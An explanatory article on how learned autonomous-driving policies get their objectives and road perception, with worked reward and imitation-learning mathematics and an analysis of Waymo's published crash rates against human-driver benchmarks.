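# Driving objectives and sensor error in learned autonomous driving policies

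## How a learned driving policy gets its objective and its picture of the road

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck in which hardware and software do some or all of the driving. Its policy is the function that turns what the vehicle observes into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path for other software to follow. Programmers used to write such functions by hand. A learned policy gets its behaviour wholly or largely from training on recordings of real driving or in a simulator.

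To drive well, a policy needs a good objective (what its designers train or tell it to achieve) and an accurate picture of the road. A car may fail to brake for a pedestrian because its policy gives too little weight to avoiding collisions, or because its perception software placed the pedestrian a metre off the road. Neither a bystander nor an investigator who has only video could tell which fault was the cause.

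Neural networks have steered vehicles since 1989, when Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN, a small network that learned to follow a road from camera images and a human driver's steering. *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues, 2019) reports that ALVINN drove up to 22 miles without intervention. Other early autonomous vehicles mostly used rule-based controllers, which developers tuned by hand after simulation and field tests. The chip maker NVIDIA revived camera-to-steering networks in 2016, and *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) places the industry's wider shift to large trained networks in 2024 and 2025.

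### From the sensors to the steering wheel

Driving systems use several kinds of sensor because each has gaps. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar, which times reflected laser light, gives depth and three-dimensional shape. Radar gives distance and speed and works well in bad weather. Satellite positioning and motion sensors track the vehicle itself. Most systems merge these data into one picture, a step called sensor fusion. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes fusion as a way to make up for the weaknesses of any single sensor.

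Suppose a cyclist is riding ahead of the car, close to a line of parked vans. Perception, the part of the system that uses sensor data to estimate what is on the road, must first detect the cyclist and classify it as one. Tracking then links the detections over time to estimate the cyclist's speed and direction. Prediction projects that motion a few seconds ahead, taking into account that the cyclist may swing out around a van door. Planning picks a path and speed that leave room for this, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Meanwhile, localization software works out where the car is, often by matching the sensor data to a detailed map.

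A mistake early in the chain is passed on to every later stage. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light, which leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision even though the planner worked correctly. Here, sensor error means any difference between the true scene and the system's estimate of it, whether it arose in the sensor, detection, classification or tracking. Information can also be lost when every component works correctly. A typical detector passes on a box and a label, such as "pedestrian", and drops the surrounding context, so a planner that receives only the box and label cannot take into account that the pedestrian was looking at a phone.

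### Separate modules and end-to-end systems

In a modular system, each link of this chain is a separate program with its own measure of success. This makes faults easier to find, because engineers can check the log to see whether the cyclist was detected and which team should investigate. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that developers may tune perception for detection scores that have little to do with planning. For example, a score based on the share of objects detected penalizes missing a parked car on a side street as much as missing a child in the lane.

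An end-to-end system is a single network, or a chain of networks trained together, that turns sensor data into planned motion. Training compares the planned motion with the motion the designers want and adjusts every part of the system, including the parts that process raw images, to reduce the difference. In principle, the network keeps the information that matters for driving and discards the rest.

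ALVINN was roughly the single undivided block that the term "end-to-end" suggests, but most current systems are not. Guan and colleagues explain that many of them still contain recognisable stages for detection, tracking, mapping and prediction, and that they are end-to-end because training ties those stages to the final plan. Their main example is UniAD, a research system that organises all of these tasks around planning.

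Companies disagree about how far to take end-to-end learning. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, told Axios that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Axios named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies taking the end-to-end approach. Thirumalai's statement is Waymo's judgement of its own trials, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo favours also reward its head start.

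The gap between the camps is probably narrower than the quotation implies. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts are trained jointly, as in an end-to-end system, but which also outputs explicit objects and road features. A separate onboard layer checks the paths it generates. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* also calls Waymo's system a hybrid and finds it close to what Tesla and Wayve describe. The explicit objects matter most when someone is trying to explain a crash, because a network that goes straight from images to steering may have no entry for "pedestrian, twelve metres ahead" to check against the video.

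### Examples, rewards and rules

Designers have three ways to give a policy its objective, and the most common starting point is a set of examples to copy. In imitation learning, the training data pair each observation with what a driver did next, and repeated training reduces the difference between the network's proposed action and the driver's. The main appeal is that nobody has to define good driving. But because the objective is only to resemble the recorded drivers, the policy inherits their habits and the gaps in their recordings. One gap is inherent in the task, because the same view of a junction calls for different steering depending on where the passenger is going. Developers therefore had to add a route command to the input. Small deviations can also compound once the car drifts into situations that the recordings do not cover.

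Another way to set the objective is to write a reward function, a formula that scores each step of driving. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries different actions, usually in a simulator, and training shifts it towards behaviour that earns a higher total score. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the terms in published driving rewards into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Many of these terms are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designers want. Speed is a common proxy for progress, but a car can earn the full speed reward while driving away from its destination.

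Good driving is hard to express as a single formula. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists travel time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience and effects on people outside the car, and someone has to convert all of these into a common unit. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators and cyclists would weigh them differently. Engineers who plan paths by optimization face the same problem, because the cost they minimize is a reward with the sign reversed.

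Designers can also write rules, such as stopping at a red light or never following closer than a set distance. Rules can make up the whole policy, as in older hand-tuned controllers, or sit on top of a learned one. Abouelazm and colleagues describe Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe distances, as one such layer over the planner.

Commercial systems mix these methods. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common sequence. Imitation first produces a policy that drives like a competent person, and reinforcement learning then trains it on rare and dangerous situations, rewarding wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer human interventions. Waymo also trains its driving model in simulation with rewards and penalties. So when a commercial car behaves as if it had the wrong objective, the fault could lie in the recordings, the reward or the rules, and outsiders seldom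 have access to any of them.

### Expected return and the limits of observation

The mathematics of rewards is short. Let R be the reward for one step, which depends on the situation, the action and the situation that follows. The return G of a drive is the sum of its rewards, and a policy's score J is the return it earns on average:

G(drive) = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T

J(policy) = E[G(drive)]

The E stands for expectation, an average over a drive's possible starting points and the random events that could happen along the way. Nobody can observe J directly, but the mean return over many drives estimates it.

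The score is used to rank policies, and the ranking depends on the weights. If the reward is −1 for each hard braking and −10,000 for a collision, a cautious policy that brakes hard three times per drive and never crashes averages −3 per drive. A bolder policy that never brakes hard but crashes once in 1,000 drives averages −10, so the cautious policy ranks higher. If the collision penalty is cut to 100, the bolder policy averages −0.1 and ranks higher instead. Training would then produce the bolder policy, and better training would produce it more reliably. Knox and colleagues point out more generally that even a perfect optimizer is only as good as the measure it optimizes.

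Knox and colleagues define a policy as a function of the state, which is the true situation. A real car has only an observation, made up of sensor readings and whatever its software has inferred from them. If a street with a child hidden behind a parked van produces the same readings as that street with nobody there, the policy has to respond identically to both, and the best it can do is choose an action that works out well on average across the two. A simulator has access to the state and can apply a penalty for hitting the child, but the policy still has to act on the car's observation.

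### One missed braking, several explanations

In a simplified model, the car has one decision to make, whether to brake or drive on. Braking always avoids the collision but carries a penalty of 1 for discomfort and delay. Driving on carries a penalty of C if there is a collision and no penalty otherwise. If driving on leads to a collision with probability p, its expected penalty is p × C. The car should brake when p × C is greater than 1, which means when p is greater than 1/C.

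If the right value of C is 10,000, the car should brake whenever the risk exceeds 0.01%, or one in ten thousand. If the designers wrongly set C to 100, the threshold rises to 1%.

Suppose the true probability of a collision if the car drives on is 0.5%, or five in a thousand. With the correct penalty and the correct probability, the expected cost of driving on is 50, and the car brakes. If the penalty C is only 100, the expected cost is 0.5, and the car drives on. But a car with the correct penalty also drives on if its perception system estimates the probability at 0.005%, a hundred times too low.

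| What is wrong | Collision penalty used | Probability used | Expected cost of driving on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | Brakes |
| Penalty 100 times too low | 100 | 0.5% | 0.5 | Drives on |
| Probability 100 times too low | 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.5 | Drives on |
| Both 10 times too low | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.5 | Drives on |

The three failures produce exactly the same expected cost, and the decision depends only on that product of penalty and probability, so an observer cannot tell them apart by watching the car. I think most engineers would consider the bottom row the worst, since either of its errors alone would leave the expected cost at 5 and the car would still brake. A team that tested its objective with perfect perception, and its perception with a sound objective, would find nothing wrong.

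Better evidence can help distinguish a penalty that is too low from a perception error. If the system logs its estimates, a recorded probability of 0.5% suggests the penalty is too low, while 0.005% suggests a perception error. Without a log, comparing many similar events may still help. A low penalty should cause them wherever the risk falls between the two thresholds, by day or night, while a perception error is more likely to cause clusters around particular objects, lighting or weather.

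The collision penalty, C, is also harder to set than it looks in the example. Abouelazm and colleagues observe that a hand-set collision penalty is difficult to interpret because its effect depends on the size of every other term. If someone doubles the penalty for hard braking to give passengers a smoother ride, the threshold doubles from 0.01% to 0.02%, and the car takes more risk even though C is unchanged. Making C enormous doesn't solve the problem, because the car would then brake hard for drifting plastic bags, and real braking, unlike braking in the example, can cause a collision from behind. A policy trained purely by imitation has no C, and its threshold is whatever the recorded drivers' behaviour implied.

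### Who is driving, and under what conditions

The consequences of such an error depend on whether a person is there to catch it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the standard levels of automation, from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 1 the system handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. Both levels count as driver assistance, because a human driver supervises throughout and has to step in when the system gets something wrong. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, makes the same distinction in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, under which a Level 2 driver must stay fully engaged at all times.

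From Level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while engaged, and the standard calls it an automated driving system, or ADS. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system must bring the car to a safe stop by itself if something fails, which makes driverless operation possible, with only passengers or nobody on board.

The levels describe who is supposed to do what, not how well they do it. A driver who stares at a phone with a Level 2 system engaged is still responsible for driving. A level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can operate at different levels at different times. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the informal label "L2++" for systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which can drive nearly all of a city trip but leave the human responsible. Such a system may make the same mistake as a robotaxi without causing a crash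 if the driver brakes in time.

Every system below Level 5 also has an operational design domain, the conditions its makers designed it for. SAE International gives the example of a feature that works only on controlled-access freeways, in slow traffic, in fair weather and with good lane markings. For a robotaxi, the domain may be a mapped part of one city. Its crash rate then applies only to those streets and conditions, so a fair comparison with human drivers has to use people driving in the same places.

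## Waymo's crash rate compared with that of human drivers

Testing whether autonomous vehicles crash more often than human drivers requires crash counts and mileage for both the automated fleet and people driving on the same streets. Waymo is one of the few robotaxi companies that publish their mileage, so for now the comparison mostly covers Waymo.

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average human driver on the city streets they serve. Their record is still too short to show whether the same is true for deaths, and Waymo has published no comparison for freeways.

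Waymo's figures to March 2026 cover 220.6 million miles with no human driver in the car. Over that distance its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 82% fewer causing any reported injury. Waymo's later figures, which cover 271.3 million miles to June 2026, give almost the same percentages.

| Outcome | Data to | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
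|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | March 2026 | 3 | 50 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Serious injury or death | June 2026 | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | March 2026 | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | June 2026 | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | March 2026 | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Any reported injury | June 2026 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

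The crash counts are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes Waymo says it avoided (55, 357 and 841 in the June release). The intervals are rough estimates based on those counts and treat the human rate as exact. Waymo plots its own 95% intervals as error bars. The serious-injury figure is the most striking but also the least certain, because it depends on three crashes.

Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Waymo's ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. That is why the reduction is 90% in San Francisco but only 65% in Los Angeles, and why its size depends heavily on how Waymo calculates the human rate.

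### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo starts with state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.

It then counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A collision between a Waymo and an ordinary car adds one crashed vehicle to Waymo's count, so the human rate has to count vehicles too. Comparing Waymo with the lower rate makes its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost twice as high as it is.

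The next adjustment is for location within a city. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. If people do 20% of their driving downtown, their average is 2.8. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair comparison is 4.8, which is what human drivers would average with the same mix of streets. Waymo reweights the human rate this way, using the share of its own miles in each small area.

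Police also never hear about many crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. This assumption affects the injury comparison more than any other, and Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate may not fit every city. Without the correction, the human rate in the June release would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably understates its advantage in those categories.

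For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that federal rules require, which include far more minor collisions than police records do. It classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside its car, regardless of fault. For example, a woman was critically injured in a July 2026 crash in Los Angeles (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). By Waymo's account, another car hit a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo car. Under Waymo's rules, a crash like this counts against Waymo even if its car did nothing wrong. The human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

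### What the comparison leaves out

The June release still excludes freeways because Waymo had driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison. Waymo may be slow to accumulate more. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has barred Waymo from the state's freeways after incidents that included three of its taxis entering a closed construction zone, and Waymo has also suspended freeway service in other states.

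The crash data also omit harm that occurs without contact with a Waymo. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that strayed onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in the right lane. An SUV driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Police records don't list vehicles that weren't hit, so for consistency Waymo leaves crashes like this one, in which nothing touched its car, out of its own count. The data would not include a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without a collision either. Hawkins (2026) reported that some safety advocates call the data incomplete.

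Comparisons of injury rates favour robotaxis partly because they can travel empty between passengers, while a human-driven car always has at least a driver who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured this effect across all US operators' driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024. In the sample Jang used to compare severity, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes with human drivers. Among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, the share was 44%. Jang concluded that occupancy explains about 42% of the apparent gap in severity.

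Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes show a reduction of the same size. This is a good answer, but the injury figure probably still makes Waymo's driving look somewhat safer than it is. As a rough test, suppose Waymo's injury count rose by the same proportion as Jang's injury share, which rises from 28% to 44%. The reduction would then fall from 82% to about 72%. Removing the correction for unreported human crashes as well would lower it to about 59%, so Waymo's cars would still do better than human drivers under two harsh assumptions.

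Other gaps could bias the comparison in either direction. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day. Late-night driving is riskier, and if robotaxis do more of it than ordinary cars, the benchmark understates how often humans would crash driving at the same hours. None of the five metropolitan areas in the comparison gets much snow. Minor collisions no longer have a benchmark. Federal rules changed in June 2025 to require companies to report only some kinds of low-damage crash, and Waymo (2025) dropped its property-damage comparison, which it had already called the least trustworthy.

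The comparison also depends on which human drivers are used as the benchmark. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or reading a text message. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that beating that average is "better than nothing" but still an unlivable standard. Waymo says a benchmark of sober drivers would be valuable, but nobody has good figures for how many miles sober and drunk people drive in each city.

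### Peer review, insurance claims and independent studies

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the main peer-reviewed version of this comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. It covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* lists the main results: 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 96% fewer intersection crashes, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes, and 82% fewer cyclist and motorcycle crashes. Peer review tests the study's method, but the study still comes from Waymo, and Quartz (2026) reported that critics have called for more evaluations from outside the company.

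Insurance claims come closer to measuring responsibility, because a third-party liability claim is a demand for payment from the insured side for harm to someone else. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims. A second study covered 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% against people driving recent models with modern driver-assistance features, which suggests that newer cars account for very little of the difference.

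The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* covers about 50 million driverless miles between July 2021 and December 2024. IIHS researchers read crash narratives to identify incidents that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, then compared them with police-reported human crashes. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower overall and 81% lower for injury crashes, close to Waymo's own estimate of 82%.

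Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Under-recording may partly explain the San Francisco result. Waymo notes that California police systematically under-record crashes with only property damage, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* also cites IIHS's warning that roughly half of all crashes are never reported to the police.

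Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind. Jang found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, automated vehicles were the striking car about once for every eight times they were struck, whereas human drivers struck and were struck equally often. At first, these findings seem to support a common suspicion that robotaxis often provoke crashes by braking abruptly, and that their low rate of causing crashes hides this.

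But a high share of rear-end crashes can also mean that other kinds have become rare, and the rates per mile support this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that, in the IIHS study, autonomous vehicles were rear-ended 40% less often than human drivers and rear-ended others 91% less often. Waymo's June data show 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169. Abrupt braking may still have contributed to individual crashes. Understanding AI found a couple of possible cases, including one where the car had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

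### How many miles it takes to compare deaths

Waymo publishes no separate death rate, because it says it has not driven far enough to get a statistically significant result. If deaths occur at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in M miles is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−r × M)

This falls to 5% when r × M is about 3. A fleet with no deaths can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, to beat the human rate after 3/r miles. NHTSA put the US rate at about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024:

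M = 3 ÷ (1.2 ÷ 100,000,000) = 250 million miles

The national death rate has been falling in recent years, which raises the number of miles without a fatal crash needed for the comparison. At 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, the requirement would be 273 million miles. Waymo's 271.3 million miles would fall just short of that if its cars had been in no fatal crashes.

They have been in at least one. In August 2026 in Dallas, a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, as police told CBS News in *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). That crash falls after the June data and outside the five areas in the comparison. Within the comparison, the three crashes in the "serious injury or worse" category mean that at most three confirmed crashes were fatal. Each one raises the distance needed:

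| Fatal crashes so far | Required value of r × M | Miles needed at 1.2 deaths per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 646 million |

With one fatal crash, Waymo would need to drive about 124 million miles beyond its June total with no further deaths, which would take about seven months at 4 million miles a week. If Waymo's rate excluded crashes like the one in Dallas, where another driver started the sequence, then for a fair comparison the human rate would also have to exclude every driver who was involved in a crash but didn't start it.

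The national rate is a rough benchmark because it includes freeways and rural roads, and because it counts people killed rather than vehicles involved. A two-car crash that kills one person adds one death but two vehicles, so the crashed-vehicle method would produce a higher human rate and a shorter distance. Slower city streets could lower the human rate. A proper test needs fatal-crash rates for the places Waymo drives, which Waymo says it will use once it has driven enough miles.

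### The Santa Monica collision and the modelled attentive driver

Besides comparing its fleet's crash rate with that of the human population, Waymo compares its cars with a model of a single driver who is sober and already looking at the hazard. It calls this driver NIEON, for "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes the company's earlier search for a benchmark that reflects a "nominal safe driver". A simulation can put the modelled driver in the same situation as the car, with a human reaction time, and calculate whether that driver would have stopped. This is a tougher standard than the average motorist, although it depends on the model's assumptions.

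On January 23, 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and a driverless Waymo hit the child, causing minor injuries. Waymo said its system detected the child as soon as they began to emerge, according to a statement reposted in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo also said a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США*, a Ukrainian report relaying TechCrunch.

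If both figures are right, the faster reaction made the impact much less severe. A car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of the same car at 6 mph. But the comparison covers only reactions, not whether a careful person would have been driving at 17 mph there.

BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the Waymo that hit a child obeyed the posted speed limits and showed the caution investigators would expect near a school. The crash happened at drop-off time, with other children and a crossing guard nearby, and an SUV blocked the view. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but Understanding AI notes that a school zone with a 15 mph limit began 40 feet away.

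A difference of 2 mph in approach speed may have mattered as much as the quick reaction that Waymo advertised. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount for every foot travelled. Braking from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253. The square of 15 is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached the child. Even the modelled human, who brakes later and reduces the square by only 17² − 14² = 93, would have slowed from 10 mph to under 3 mph. These calculations assume that the child appeared at the same distance in front of the car, although a slower car would have reached the SUV at a different moment.

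If Waymo's account is accurate, its sensors worked properly once the child was visible. The remaining question is whether the policy chose too high a speed while the child was hidden. If it did, the software may have underestimated the chance that a child was behind the SUV, or given that chance too little weight relative to making progress down the street. But NHTSA might conclude that 17 mph was reasonable. These possibilities don't establish which component, if any, was faulty, or whether Waymo's trained model, a written speed rule or the separate layer that checks the model's paths set the speed.

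### Tesla, other operators and disengagement counts

Waymo's results are weak evidence about other companies' cars. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared early driverless operations in San Francisco with human Uber drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers', while the rate for Cruise, then its main competitor, was significantly higher. The sample was small, with about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three-quarters of a million for Cruise.

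There is too little public information to calculate a reliable crash rate for Tesla's robotaxis. A spring 2026 review by Understanding AI found that Tesla had reported two injury crashes in July 2025 and none since. Tesla redacts most of the important details, and its service is much smaller than Waymo's. Federal crash reports don't include mileage, so calculating a rate from those counts requires a separate figure for distance.

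Human drivers in Austin, where Tesla launched, have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles on Waymo's benchmark. By the formula used above for deaths, Tesla would need roughly 0.9 million miles without an injury crash to claim a lower rate than human drivers with 95% confidence. With the two July crashes included, it would need about 1.9 million. Those miles would have to be comparable to Waymo's, with nobody supervising from inside the car. The Los Angeles Times reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab a day after its Austin launch.

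Companies classify driverless cars differently in their crash filings. Jang found that Waymo enters "None" as the driver type, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects only "None" gets 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies. Tow-aways are also a misleading measure of crash severity, because fleet operators tow cars that can't resume driving by themselves, however light the damage.

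Raw incident totals are even less useful because they don't account for distance driven. NHTSA's records contain 537 injury or property-damage incidents involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). But Waymo, the source of about two-thirds of the reports, drove roughly 120 million driverless miles in 2025, more than twice what it had driven in the previous three and a half years.

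Before there were enough driverless miles to count crashes, people often ranked companies by disengagements, the occasions when a test car's automation switched off or its human driver took over. California has required companies to report these from testing. Disengagements per mile are hard to interpret because companies differ in when they tell their drivers to intervene, and a cautious driver who takes over early makes the software look worse than one who waits. A company that tests on wide suburban roads will also report fewer disengagements than one that tests downtown, even with identical software. A takeover for an awkward lane change counts the same as one that prevented a death, and there are no takeovers to count once the car has no human driver.

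## Policies that copy human driving

Crash rates measure how the whole car performs and rarely show which part of its software failed. Training experiments can be more specific because researchers can change one factor and repeat the same test. Researchers have long run such experiments on imitation learning, and in several of them a policy drove badly even though it had accurate information about the road. The fault in those cases must lie in the objective, the training data or the network that learned from them.

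### Why matching the driver is only a proxy

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, adjusts the policy to raise the average value of

log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the driver's recorded action a in situation s. The formula has no term for collisions, traffic law or reaching the destination. The policy learns about these only indirectly, from drivers who mostly stayed out of trouble.

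A policy that copies human driving is scored on how closely it matches the recording, which is a proxy for driving well. A small steering error lowers the score about as much on an empty street as beside a cyclist. Routine driving also dominates the average score. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Naumann, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 8,000 hours of driving assembled at NVIDIA, of which 91.8% was lane keeping, 5.2% turns and 3% lane changes. A policy could score well on such data and still turn poorly.

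### How small errors compound

Small deviations compound because the policy is trained only on situations that the recorded driver got into. If the car drifts 20 cm towards the kerb, the camera shows views that were rare in the training data, so the policy's next error is likely to be larger.

Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell proved a limit on the resulting damage in 2010. In the form given by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, it is:

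expected cost of the learned policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + T² × ε

T is the number of decisions in the drive. The error rate ε is the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert in the situations that the expert's own driving produces. The cost of each step must be between 0 and 1.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the T² growth in error with a short argument, which assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. The chance that the policy makes its first mistake at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it makes mistakes at all T − t + 1 steps from t to the end of the drive. The total error grows with T² because a longer drive gives the policy more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps after it.

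For example, a policy might make ten decisions per second and disagree with the expert once in 10,000 decisions. A good step receives a penalty of 0 and a bad one receives a penalty of 1.

| Length of drive | Decisions (T) | Cost if each mistake spoils one step | Cost if the policy never recovers | Upper limit, T² × ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 100 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 0.1 | 48 | 100 |
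| About 17 minutes | 10,000 | 1 | about 3,700 | 10,000 |

Lengthening a drive from 10 seconds to 100 multiplies the number of bad steps by almost 100 if the policy never recovers from a mistake, but only by 10 if each mistake stays isolated. The growth slows on the longest drive because a drive can't have more bad steps than it has steps.

The limit is a worst case. Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach quadratic growth, but a car that is slightly off-centre can usually steer back. If a single wrong action adds at most u to the cost once the expert takes over, the extra cost is at most u × T × ε, which grows in proportion to the length of the drive. But ε is then the error rate in the situations the learned policy itself gets into, which ordinary recordings don't cover.

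The DAgger method lets the policy drive, asks the expert what they would have done in each situation, adds the answers to the training data and repeats. It was tested on a racing game, among other tasks. It is harder to use on a public road, where an early version of the policy may drive into danger before anyone can label its mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* also proves that, in the worst case, asking the expert questions works no better than plain copying.

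### ChauffeurNet's shifted paths and added penalties

Waymo researchers tried to avoid needing such an expert. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a planner on about 60 days of continuous human driving, leaving out highways and long periods when the car was stationary. They report 30 million examples in one place and about 26 million in another.

Only the planning was learned by imitation. A separate perception system drew a map-like picture of an 80-by-80-metre area, showing other road users as boxes, along with lanes, traffic lights, speed limits, the route and the car's recent positions. The network used this picture to produce a two-second path, and a conventional controller turned the path into steering and acceleration.

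Human drivers slow down before a stop sign, so a network given the trail of the car's past positions can learn to predict the stop from the slowing instead of from the sign. When such a network drives by itself, nothing triggers the slowing and the car never stops. Bansal and colleagues therefore removed the trail from half of the training examples, leaving only the current position, so that the network had to rely on the sign. Every version they tested had this change, so their results don't show how much it helped.

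The researchers also created artificial mistakes for the network to correct. They took a recorded path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in either direction, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve back to the original destination. They kept even the altered paths that hit other vehicles or left the road, but gave every altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one so that the network would not learn to swerve.

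Next came explicit penalties. For a picture of W × H pixels, the collision penalty at each future moment was

(1 / WH) × Σ B(x, y) × Obj(x, y)

where B is the probability that the car will cover a given pixel and Obj is 1 if another road user occupies that pixel and 0 otherwise. A similar term penalized any overlap with areas off the road. The recordings contained no collisions, so the collision penalty would have had little effect after early training without the altered paths. A third term kept the car close to the shape of the intended path, whatever its speed.

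In the final version, the researchers switched off the copying objective for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties and some supporting prediction tasks. They compared five versions in closed-loop tests, in which the policy drives a simulated car and its actions affect what happens next.

| Training | Passing a parked car (20 trials) | Recovering from an off-centre start (20 trials) |
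|---|---|---|
| Copying, with the trail deleted from half the examples | Hit it about half the time, sometimes got stuck behind it | Never recovered |
| The same, plus altered paths | Hit it about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds |
| The same, plus penalties | Hit it about half the time | Recovered at lower speeds |
| The same, with half the weight on copying | Hit it about half the time | Always recovered |
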